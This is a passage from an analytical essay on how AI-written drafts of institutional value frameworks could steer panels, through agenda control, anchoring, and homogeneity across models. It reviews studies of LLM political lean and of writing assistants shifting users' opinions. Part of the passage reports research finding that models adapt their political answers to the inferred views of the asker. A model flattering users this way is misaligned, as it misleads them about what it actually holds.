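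highest acceptable proposal = 50 + (50 − 20) = 80

The drafter proposes 80. The median member votes yes. So does everyone who wants more than 50, because they are closer to 80 than to 20. The proposal passes, although more than half of the panel would have preferred 50 to 80.

A drafter that overshoots gains nothing. A proposal of 90 is 40 points from the median member's view, so it loses and the rule stays at 20. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the drafter knows what the voters want. A language model that wrote a draft without that knowledge might well overshoot. A system that had first collected every member's opinion would be much better able to find the 80, if someone had set it up to do so.

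The drafter's power also depends on what happens if the proposal fails:

| Existing rule | What the median member accepts | Result of a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60, because nothing higher can pass |

Romer and Rosenthal wrote that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat". They drew the odd conclusion that voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them. If a failed vote means no money and no school, voters will approve almost any budget. They proposed testing the theory in Oregon, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916. A district that had spent little in 1916 had a low fallback, so its school board should have been able to pass a bigger budget.

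Institutions writing their first value framework are often at the top of this table. A hospital with no policy on who gets a scarce treatment has a terrible fallback, particularly if an epidemic is coming, so its ethics committee might reasonably accept a draft it thinks is badly wrong in several places.

If members can amend the draft freely, the drafter's advantage disappears. Somebody moves to replace 80 with 50, everyone who wants 50 or less supports the change, and no further amendment can beat it, so the result returns to 50 whatever the draft said. Romer and Rosenthal trace the drafter's power to "barriers to entry" in making alternative proposals, and AI could lower these barriers. A panel member with no legal training can now get a rival text from a chatbot in a minute, but this helps only if the rules let the member put it to a vote.

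In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal himself later cautioned that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It covers a single vote with full turnout and no bargaining among voters. It also leaves out reasons, so a drafter in the model cannot persuade anyone, while real drafters usually try to.

### When the rule has more than one dimension

The reassuring result about amendments depends on the options lying on a single scale. A constitution for an AI model covers many issues, including privacy, honesty, danger and political balance, and members who agree on one may disagree on another. With several issues, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a drafter who controls the order of votes can use such a cycle to steer the outcome.

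*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a panel of three voters and four options, A, B, C and D, listed from the drafter's most preferred to least preferred. D is the existing rule, so the panel starts from the option the drafter likes least.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | A | B | C | D |
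| Member 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Member 3 | C | D | A | B |

The drafter first proposes C, which beats D because members 2 and 3 prefer it. Then it proposes B, which beats C with the votes of members 1 and 2. Finally it proposes A, which beats B with the votes of members 1 and 3. The panel has moved from D to A in three majority votes, even though all three members prefer D to A.

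Ali and colleagues show that the members could not have avoided this by thinking ahead, as long as the drafter can adjust each proposal to the result of the previous vote. If the members reject C in the first round, the drafter can use the two remaining rounds to get from D to C and then from C to B. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending at A and ending at B. Members 1 and 3 prefer A, so they vote yes, knowing where it will lead. To prevent this, the members would need to promise each other to reject every proposal, but nobody can rely on such a promise, because in the last round members 2 and 3 would rather have C than D.

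In general, a drafter with enough rounds gets their favourite outcome whenever every other policy has an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard model when there are three or more dimensions. A drafter can also create it by bundling a simple question with unrelated ones.

In a common design for AI-assisted drafting, the system writes a text, members comment, the system revises it, and the cycle repeats. If only one party writes the text that goes to a vote, extra rounds can increase that party's control, even though they feel like free amendment. Ali and colleagues find that the drafter does best with a moderate number of rounds and a fixed deadline. Other theorists they cite found that the drafter is much weaker if the group can keep reopening the question indefinitely.

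The theorem describes a drafter who has a goal, knows everyone's preferences and plans several votes ahead. A language model revising a clause in response to comments may do none of this, but the people who run the process might. They choose the prompt, decide which version goes forward and set the deadline. In most cases they will control the agenda through the AI draft. Members who distrust the model but trust the organisers could overlook the organisers' influence.

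### The single text at Camp David

Control over the text can also help the people who negotiate over it. In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Each side arrived with its own position, and comparing the two mostly produced arguments. The Americans instead wrote a single draft that belonged to neither side, and repeatedly asked each delegation what was wrong with it and revised it. Roger Fisher and William Ury, whose book *Getting to Yes* made the method famous, count about 23 drafts in 13 days. Carter then recommended the final text, and both leaders signed it.

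A single text helped for reasons that would apply to many panels. Criticising a draft is easier than making a concession, because nobody has to give up a position in front of an opponent. Neither leader had to accept the other's wording, and the two delegations could discuss a particular sentence even though they could hardly discuss an agreement in general.

Both sides also had protections that the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model lack. Egypt and Israel could each refuse to sign, and neither could be outvoted, so the Americans needed a text that both preferred to no agreement. Ali and colleagues' result about bundling, in which a drafter adds side benefits to a proposal to get their way, likewise holds only for voting rules that give nobody a veto. The delegations were also expert and had firm views before they saw the American draft.

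Even so, the Americans had room to choose, because many different texts could have been better than failure for both sides, and the drafter had the most influence over which of them the parties considered. People outside the talks had no such protection. One of the two agreements concerned the future of the West Bank and Gaza, but no Palestinian representatives took part, and the negotiations on self-government that followed failed. A group with no seat on a panel cannot object to the draft, however many rounds of criticism the drafter invites.

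So the case supports using a common draft when opponents are stuck, everyone affected has a veto or something close to it, and the drafter makes substantial revisions. It offers much less support for an AI draft that a panel sees once, late in the process, and can pass by majority vote.

### An advantage from speaking first

The third route is the discussion itself. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a computer simulation to test whether early speakers would have more influence even in a group whose members had no psychological biases. They call such an advantage "anchoring", but unlike the effect in the experiments with wheels and river lengths, it comes from the order in which people speak and doesn't require anyone to make an error.

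1. A group has between 3 and 99 members, who have to rank three options. Allowing ties, there are 13 possible rankings, and each member starts with one of them at random.
2. The members speak one at a time in a fixed order. Each states their current ranking once per round.
3. After every statement, all the other members move towards it. How far they move depends on the speaker's weight, a random number from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 means that everyone ignores the speaker, 0.5 means that they meet the speaker halfway, and 1 means that they adopt the speaker's ranking. All members agree on each speaker's weight.
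4. Discussion lasts for up to five rounds, though views usually settle after about three.
5. The group then decides by majority vote between each pair of options. The researchers check whose starting view was closest to the result.

In groups of three, the first speaker's starting view was the closest, or tied for closest, in about 54 percent of runs, compared with about 25 percent for members who neither spoke first nor had the highest weight. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were 35 to 37 percent and about 8 percent, respectively. The simulation picked first speakers at random, so they had done nothing to earn this advantage.

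A simplified version with numbers shows where the advantage comes from. Three members start at 2, 6 and 10, an average of 6, and each moves halfway towards every number they hear. The member at 2 speaks first, so the others move to 4 and 6. The second speaker says 4, despite having come in believing 6, which moves the first member up to 3 and the last down to 5. The last member therefore says 5, and nobody else ever hears the original 10. After a few more rounds, everyone settles at about 4.3. If they speak in the reverse order, they settle at about 7.7.

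Only the first speaker gives the group their original view. In the simulation, the second speaker had roughly half the first speaker's advantage, the third had a small advantage and the fifth had practically none. Rafiee Rad and colleagues doubt that changing the order in later rounds would help much, because by then everyone has moved towards the first speaker's view.

Speaking first usually mattered more than being influential. In groups of three, the member with the highest weight came closest in about 64 percent of runs, more often than the first speaker. In groups of seven, the member with the highest weight came closest in only 32 percent of runs, less often than the first speaker. The two advantages also reinforced each other. In groups of 23 or more, a first speaker who also had the highest weight came closest every time.

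How much of this would hold in a real panel depends on the third step, in which members move towards every speaker they give any weight. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues stopped members from giving any speaker more weight than their own view, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 to 4.7 percentage points on their main measure of distance. First speakers with a weight near zero had no advantage and may have been slightly worse off. The simulated members also never give reasons. Rafiee Rad and colleagues suspect that the first reasons would have extra influence, as the first rankings do, but have not tested this.

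Like a first speaker's view, an AI draft reaches members in its original form, before they have heard one another. If each member shifts a little towards the draft while reading it, even the first person to speak will report an altered view. The draft may also carry a lot of weight if the organisers present it as a careful synthesis.

The comparison fails in other respects, some of which make an AI draft riskier than a first speaker and some less risky. A first speaker listens and moves towards the others, but a printed draft stays the same until someone edits it, and members reread it in every round. If the speaker in the numerical example had kept repeating 2, the other two would have ended up at 2 as well. On the other hand, members can ignore a machine's opinion in a way that would be rude with a colleague, and giving it a weight near zero removes the advantage. They can also keep one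 clause of the draft and strike the next, which the simulation doesn't allow. Finally, a first speaker is a member of the group, whose view has as much right to prevail as any other, while the position in an AI draft may be one that nobody on the panel held.

Drawing a group towards one view had a benefit in the simulation. The runs with the strongest advantage for the first speaker also tended to end with more orderly preferences, of the kind that prevent majority votes from cycling between options. A shared starting point could therefore protect a panel against the sequence of votes that led from D to A. But the starting point also gains influence, and Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider this unfair when a question has no independently correct answer and the value of deliberating lies in giving everyone an equal say.

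They suggest dividing a large group into smaller ones that deliberate separately, so that no single first speaker influences everyone. They have not yet simulated this conjecture, and the method would limit the influence of a draft less than that of a first speaker. Five small groups have five first speakers, but if all five groups receive the same AI draft, they still share one starting point. Giving each group its own draft would help only if the drafts differed in substance.

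## What AI drafts lean towards and how alike they are

Premise 1 is that AI drafts lean in particular directions and resemble one another. Few researchers have asked several models to draft the same value framework and compared the results. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, essays and comments on regulations, and the lean looks different in each.

### Political lean depends on the task and on who asks

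Since 2023, studies have usually placed chatbots on the political left. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested fell in the economically left, socially libertarian part of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran 300 variations of the same test, across 14 languages, on eight open models. Most leaned that way on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format shifted the scores.

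Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, political questions. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", this share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat instead raised the share less, to between 85 and 93 percent. One explanation is that the models already assumed a left-leaning audience. With no introduction, they mostly guessed that the asker was a researcher or academic, and 75 percent of the time they expected that person to want the answer Democrats prefer.

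If drafts behave like these answers, a conservative ministry and a progressive charity could each receive a draft that leans towards its own views. These biases would partly cancel out across institutions, but each panel would still start from a text that fits the views of whoever wrote the prompt.

A questionnaire also forces a choice that ordinary writing doesn't. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports and compared them with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The summaries showed no uniform lean to the left. But a first draft has no source to follow, so its author has to decide what to include.

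### Comments on real regulations

The test closest to drafting comes from US federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and anyone may comment before it becomes final. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the proposals from 558 rulemakings, asked how each proposal should change, and compared the answers with the public's comments. The models' comments resembled human ones much more in style than in content. The table compares GPT-5 mini with the human commenters.

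| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| oppose it | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| argue about what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

This lean towards compromise may come partly from the question, since asking how a rule should change invites modifications rather than outright rejection. The question doesn't so easily explain why moral arguments nearly vanished, which is a more serious problem for a value framework. Asking for a constitution would presumably bring back some moral arguments, but nobody has measured how many.

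Spangher and colleagues also measured how often models agreed with real commenters who addressed the same point. Most models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68 percent of the time and with unions 38 percent. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with other groups, but the gap was larger for the models. So models that answer a questionnaire like Democrats can still side with government and industry against unions when they comment on a regulation, which makes the label "left-leaning" a poor guide to what they will put in a policy.

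An AI draft can add options as well as omit them. Between 55 and 63 percent of the models' claims addressed a topic that the public had raised but made a point that no commenter had made. However, Spangher and colleagues found that the models' critiques were general and offered little evidence.

### How models change what people write

People's writing also leaned towards neutrality when a model helped them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to a control group without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly, for information, advice or less than 40 percent of their text, and 27 relied on it heavily.

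A different model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or took no side. The share that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the control essays had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays were also more alike, while light users' essays were much like the control group's. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

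The 68.9 percent figure does not isolate the model's effect, because access to the model was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the model write their essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would group heavy users with people who barely used the model.

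The second part of the research doesn't have this weakness. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's feedback on each and the student's revision. They gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students had made small changes in many directions. All three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, towards a kind of text no student had written.

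This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the judgment. On this topic the models generally moved essays towards supporting the technology rather than towards neutrality, so the common direction seems to depend on the subject. Some of the measured shift was in style, since the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and added adjectives.

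Abdulhai and colleagues studied about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human reviews. They were also 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human reviewers paid more attention to clarity and relevance. The difference in criteria matters here because a value framework consists largely of criteria. But here too, the people who used AI chose to do so, in this case against the conference's rules, and they may have reviewed differently from the others even without it.

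Writers may not notice such changes as they happen. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found in *Reactive Writers* that people elaborated on ideas from an AI's suggestions while feeling fully in control.

### Whether different models draft alike

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

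Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those scores are high partly because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Even answers with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained after they allowed for this, with the original pairs scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their scores don't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from models, but people have also used it since antiquity.

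Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and a range of models three creativity tests, one of which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when they included only one model per developer. The models are now old, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing policy, but the human comparison makes this better evidence of likeness than the raw similarity scores.

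Models' values look even more alike. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each action expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. They then built a profile of how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99, while between pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Yet the models' average profile also had a 0.99 correlation with the human average. If drafts followed this pattern, they would cover a narrower range of values than people hold, but would not lean away from the human average. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise found that advanced models converge on a concentrated, idealised set of values and do not reflect human diversity.

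The contrast with people is probably exaggerated. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000, so the human profiles vary more by chance. Two models can also choose security equally often overall but disagree about when to choose it.

That kind of disagreement is common in hard cases. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, and twelve models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's favoured efficiency. The requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary drafting would probably produce less disagreement. In a smaller study, *How Does Thinking Mode Change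 LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), models from five developers also disagreed on 21 of 100 moral cases.

Even when models reach the same verdict as people, they may give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge the same moral cases and choose the principles behind each judgment from a list of ten, including harm, justice and promise-keeping. They measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two judges shared by the number either chose. If one judge chose harm and respect and the other chose harm and justice, the overlap would be one third. In everyday moral cases, average overlap was 0.687 between leading models, 0.420 between people, and 0.350 between people and models in general. But when judges had to pick a single reason in cases about justice, the leading models agreed with one another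 only slightly more than people did.

A list of reasons can also look more varied than it is. In one example from *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), six answers to a dilemma mentioned several affected groups but followed the same reasoning and made the same recommendation. A panel reading such a draft might assume someone had already weighed the alternatives.

The evidence on legislative text is thinner. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) had six models write the official reasons for 15 changes to Romanian law. Three models from two developers came equally close to the published reasons. This doesn't show that their drafts were alike, because two texts can be equally close to a third and still differ from each other.

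*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity between different developers' models to similar designs, similar training objectives and overlapping fine-tuning methods. If that is right, switching developers would give a panel less variety than switching human drafters. The disagreements in hard cases suggest that switching developers would still add some variety on the clauses where a panel most needs it.

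### Ten towns with the same draft

How much AI drafts narrow the range of options depends more on how alike the drafts are than on which way they lean, because an option survives as long as at least one draft includes it. Suppose ten towns each write a policy on using AI to allocate emergency housing. One option worth considering is to let applicants ask for a human review. For simplicity, assume that any drafter starting from scratch has a 20 percent chance of thinking of this option, and that no town adds it later.

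If the ten drafters work independently, each with a 20 percent chance of including the review, the chance that at least one town considers it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If all ten start from the same AI draft, the review is either in every draft or in none, so the chance is 20 percent.

| Where the drafts come from | Chance that at least one town considers the review |
|---|---|
| Ten independent drafters | 89% |
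| Ten independent drafters with a slant against the review, which halves each one's chance of including it | 65% |
| One AI draft for seven towns, independent drafters for three | 59% |
| Three independent model policies, which the ten towns copy | 49% |
| One AI draft for all ten towns | 20% |

The shared draft in the last row has no slant, but it does more damage than the slant in the second row. On average, two towns consider the review in every row except the second, where the average is one. The averages therefore don't show the effect of sharing a draft.

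If one town has a human review, the other nine can compare their policies with it. They can see how often reviewers overturn a decision, and applicants elsewhere can ask why they don't have the same right. If no town has it, the omission is hard to notice, and ten matching policies may look like ten independent judgments that the review wasn't needed. If the towns used different models, the chance that at least one would have the review would be somewhere between 20 and 89 percent, depending on how often those models leave out the same things.

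### Editing, prompting and borrowing

Real towns would edit their drafts. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. The complete drafts the assistant generated were very similar, with many stories beginning "I woke up". Participants' changes recovered much of the lost variety, though by most measures the finished texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote without AI. In the example, if each town had even a 5 percent chance of adding a missing human review while editing, the bottom row would rise from 20 to 52 percent.

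Jo and Raghavan also paid some participants for originality and others for quality. Among participants using AI, those paid for originality wrote more varied pitches. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A town has no such incentive, since its residents want a good housing policy rather than an unusual one. Participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar texts, so practice alone may not help. Light editing by a model can also remove variety. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that AI rewriting made the complexity of texts more uniform in four collections, including one from Congress.

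Better prompts might widen the range of a model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied by the study's measures. The strongest rewording reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but it did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. Wenger and Kenett found that asking for more creativity helped only slightly.

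Spangher and colleagues had models comment as seven kinds of stakeholder. With these personas, GPT-5 made 60 percent of the claims the public had made, up from 38 percent, mainly because it wrote far more. The personas did little to change which groups' positions it supported overall. They therefore seem useful for collecting options before drafting, when a longer list is an advantage, but not for correcting the slant of a single draft. Using several models might also help, though their similarities limit how much.

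Another reply is that human drafters also copy one another, as Rosário said of Brazilian councillors. *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (Rockmore, Fang and colleagues, 2017) provides good evidence of this. It traced the topics in 591 constitutions from 1789 to 2008 and found that countries had largely recombined ideas from earlier texts, and that a small number of constitutions supplied much of the innovation. The fair comparison for an AI draft is therefore closer to the table's 49 percent than to its 89 percent.

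But countries often vary what they borrow from each other. *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* (2016) found that constitutions with similar wording don't always have similar provisions, and that local circumstances lead countries to add new ones. Human drafters also choose among many precedents and usually know which one they are copying, whereas a town that receives an AI draft may not know that nine others have received nearly the same text.

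Later models may also be less slanted, though the evidence for this is modest. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's agreement with its most favoured group was 30 percentage points higher than its agreement with unions, but the gap was only 7 points for the newer and larger GPT-5. Later models may be less alike too, but there is less reason to expect this. When Madur let models reason before answering, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on the 21 disputed cases rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This tentative result suggests that more reasoning could make models more alike on the questions where they now differ most.

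## Experiments on writing with AI suggestions

So far, the evidence for premise 2 has come from studies of numerical estimates, product designs and default options. Experiments with AI writing assistants are closer to a situation where an AI writes the draft. In these experiments, a language model suggests text as people write about public issues, and researchers examine what they wrote and, in some cases, what they think afterwards.

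### Suggestions with a deliberate bias

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues. The paper reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. It suggested how to continue the text, like email autocomplete.

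*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. Another group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured testing, and could press tab to accept them. The remaining participants read a list of the model's arguments for testing and then wrote without the assistant. Everyone then filled in a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

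People who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than the control group. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of its words.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about one of four topics, and the assistant this time used GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, its suggestions were biased towards liberal positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and towards conservative positions on fracking and voting rights for felons. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its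 position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

Few of the people who had the AI assistant realised that it had influenced them. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied its influence, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These experiments extend an earlier one with GPT-3. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, a third had an assistant that praised social media, and a third had one that criticised it. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the positive assistant said social media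 was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided.

Assisted and unassisted participants differed by about 0.5 standard deviations in their essays but only about 0.2 in the opinions they reported in the survey, so some participants probably wrote things they didn't quite believe. If panel members behave similarly, asking them privately what they think would reveal only part of a draft's influence.

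Haste explains part of the shift in the essays. Participants who finished in less than 160 seconds shifted about twice as much as those who took four to six minutes, but even the slower writers shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants chose their own pace, so this doesn't show that forcing people to slow down would halve the effect.

People were also worse at noticing a bias they shared. Ten percent of participants who already agreed with their assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. A panel whose members all lean the same way as the draft would probably be bad at reviewing it.

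### Reading arguments and writing with them

In the experiment on testing, people who read the list of arguments changed their views less than people who wrote with the assistant, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute the rest partly to people putting the assistant's views into their own writing.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the biased arguments fresher in their memory. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. Any explanation must also account for the people whose opinions shifted even though they accepted no suggestions.

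In interviews, Bhat and colleagues replayed 19 writing sessions to the people who had written them and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions had often appeared before the writers finished working out their own ideas. The writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is an easier test to pass, instead of what they themselves thought. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another changed "overall, social media is good for society" only by deleting "overall". This fits the adjustment explanation of anchoring. Rejected suggestions also influenced the writing, because some writers argued against them and so wrote about a topic the assistant had introduced.

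Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch's group. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, apparently because they spent time judging its suggestions. They also wrote about a narrower range of topics than the control group. This is evidence that an assistant can narrow what people write about as well as slant it, although each assistant in the experiment argued only one side, and a balanced one might have narrowed the topics less.

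A panel member who reads an AI draft and then votes on it is in a similar position to the participants who read the list, while one who edits the draft clause by clause is closer to those who wrote with the assistant. If the comparison holds, the members most involved in revising a draft could be the ones whose opinions change most. But the list and the assistant also differed in timing, since participants saw the list once, before they began, while the assistant kept suggesting ways to continue their sentences as they wrote.

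Some suggestions have little effect. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé III in which people writing stories received single-word suggestions that went against gender stereotypes, but the stereotypes persisted. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote both with and without a suggestion from an AI. With the suggestion, their texts were closer to the AI's in vocabulary and sentence structure, but the increase in similarity of meaning was not statistically significant. The effects came mainly from an analytical task in which the AI gave a complete answer, and were smaller in a creative task in which it gave only a scaffold. Because the kind of help and the kind of task varied together, the study can't separate their effects.

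### How much of a complete draft survives

Panels usually receive a whole text, and *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how people edit one. In the study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For every proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph from one of these inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

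Participants changed the model's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of their changes were minor. In 63 percent of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had already written themselves, so they weren't just saving effort. About half of those who preferred the model's version said it expressed their opinion better.

They may have been right, since many people find it hard to put their views into words. But readers who didn't know who had written the paragraphs thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme opinions and were more confident. The writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Abdulhai's group, by contrast, found that heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays. This may be because Röttger's models already had the writer's position and stated it more forcefully, while a model without one may produce more hedged text. A draft for a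 panel could be more extreme or more neutral, depending on how much the organisers put in the prompt.

Professionals vary far more in how much AI-written text they keep. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed security analysts who received an AI-written closing report for each of 108 incidents. They kept a median of 96.7 percent of each draft. They used 35 drafts word for word and discarded ten completely, and when they rejected a draft, they tended to start again instead of saving its good parts. In contrast, a professional in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) kept only 7.9 percent of the text that an AI system had written to answer a client's questions. The professional kept none of the text on pricing, because the system had left placeholders there for a human to fill in. An AI system drafting a constitution could also leave placeholders for the most contested clauses,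 so that members would have to write them.

Editing an AI-written text restores some of a person's own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI-written texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. The edits moved the texts towards each person's unaided style, but the edited texts were still closer to the AI's style, and more like other people's edited texts than like the editor's own unaided writing. Yet participants felt that the edited texts represented them just as well as what they had written alone. The study examined style rather than values, and participants had supplied the content themselves, so it shows only that people can overlook what remains of an AI draft after they edit it.

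### Effort, incentives and expertise

Incentives can change how much AI-written text people keep. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment on product pitches, the median participant paid for quality took 87 percent of the final text from the AI, compared with 67 percent for those paid for originality. In their experiment on short stories, participants paid for originality spent up to 50 percent more time writing prompts, but their stories were not correspondingly more varied. Asking a chatbot for another version may therefore be a poor substitute for rewriting a clause oneself.

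In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers were paid to edit abstracts of scientific papers to a standard that expert reviewers would accept. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they edited the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, partly because they found the AI-written ones more readable. The lighter editing may not have been careless, since reviewers' decisions did not depend on which kind of abstract the researchers had started from. But *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which reanalysed the edits, found that the edited AI abstracts still differed measurably from human ones.

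*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes the case most like the work of a real drafting body. Thirteen climate scientists, many with experience leading major international reports, spent five weeks assessing whether a system of Atlantic currents is stable. An assistant based on Google's Gemini wrote an outline, which the scientists revised. The assistant then expanded the revised outline into a full draft, which they also revised.

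The final report had counterparts for 93.9 percent of the draft's sentences, and 58.3 percent of the report's own sentences had no counterpart in the draft. A counterpart only had to cover the same theme, so a sentence could count as retained even if the scientists had changed its claim. They rejected the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, lowered the stated confidence that humans were responsible, and added evidence for stability that the draft had missed.

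The scientists found an omission, which is encouraging, but they could compare the text with a large literature. A panel writing about values has nothing equivalent. The scientists also kept 98.8 percent of the sentences in the outline, so the assistant largely determined which topics the report would cover, even though they added more.

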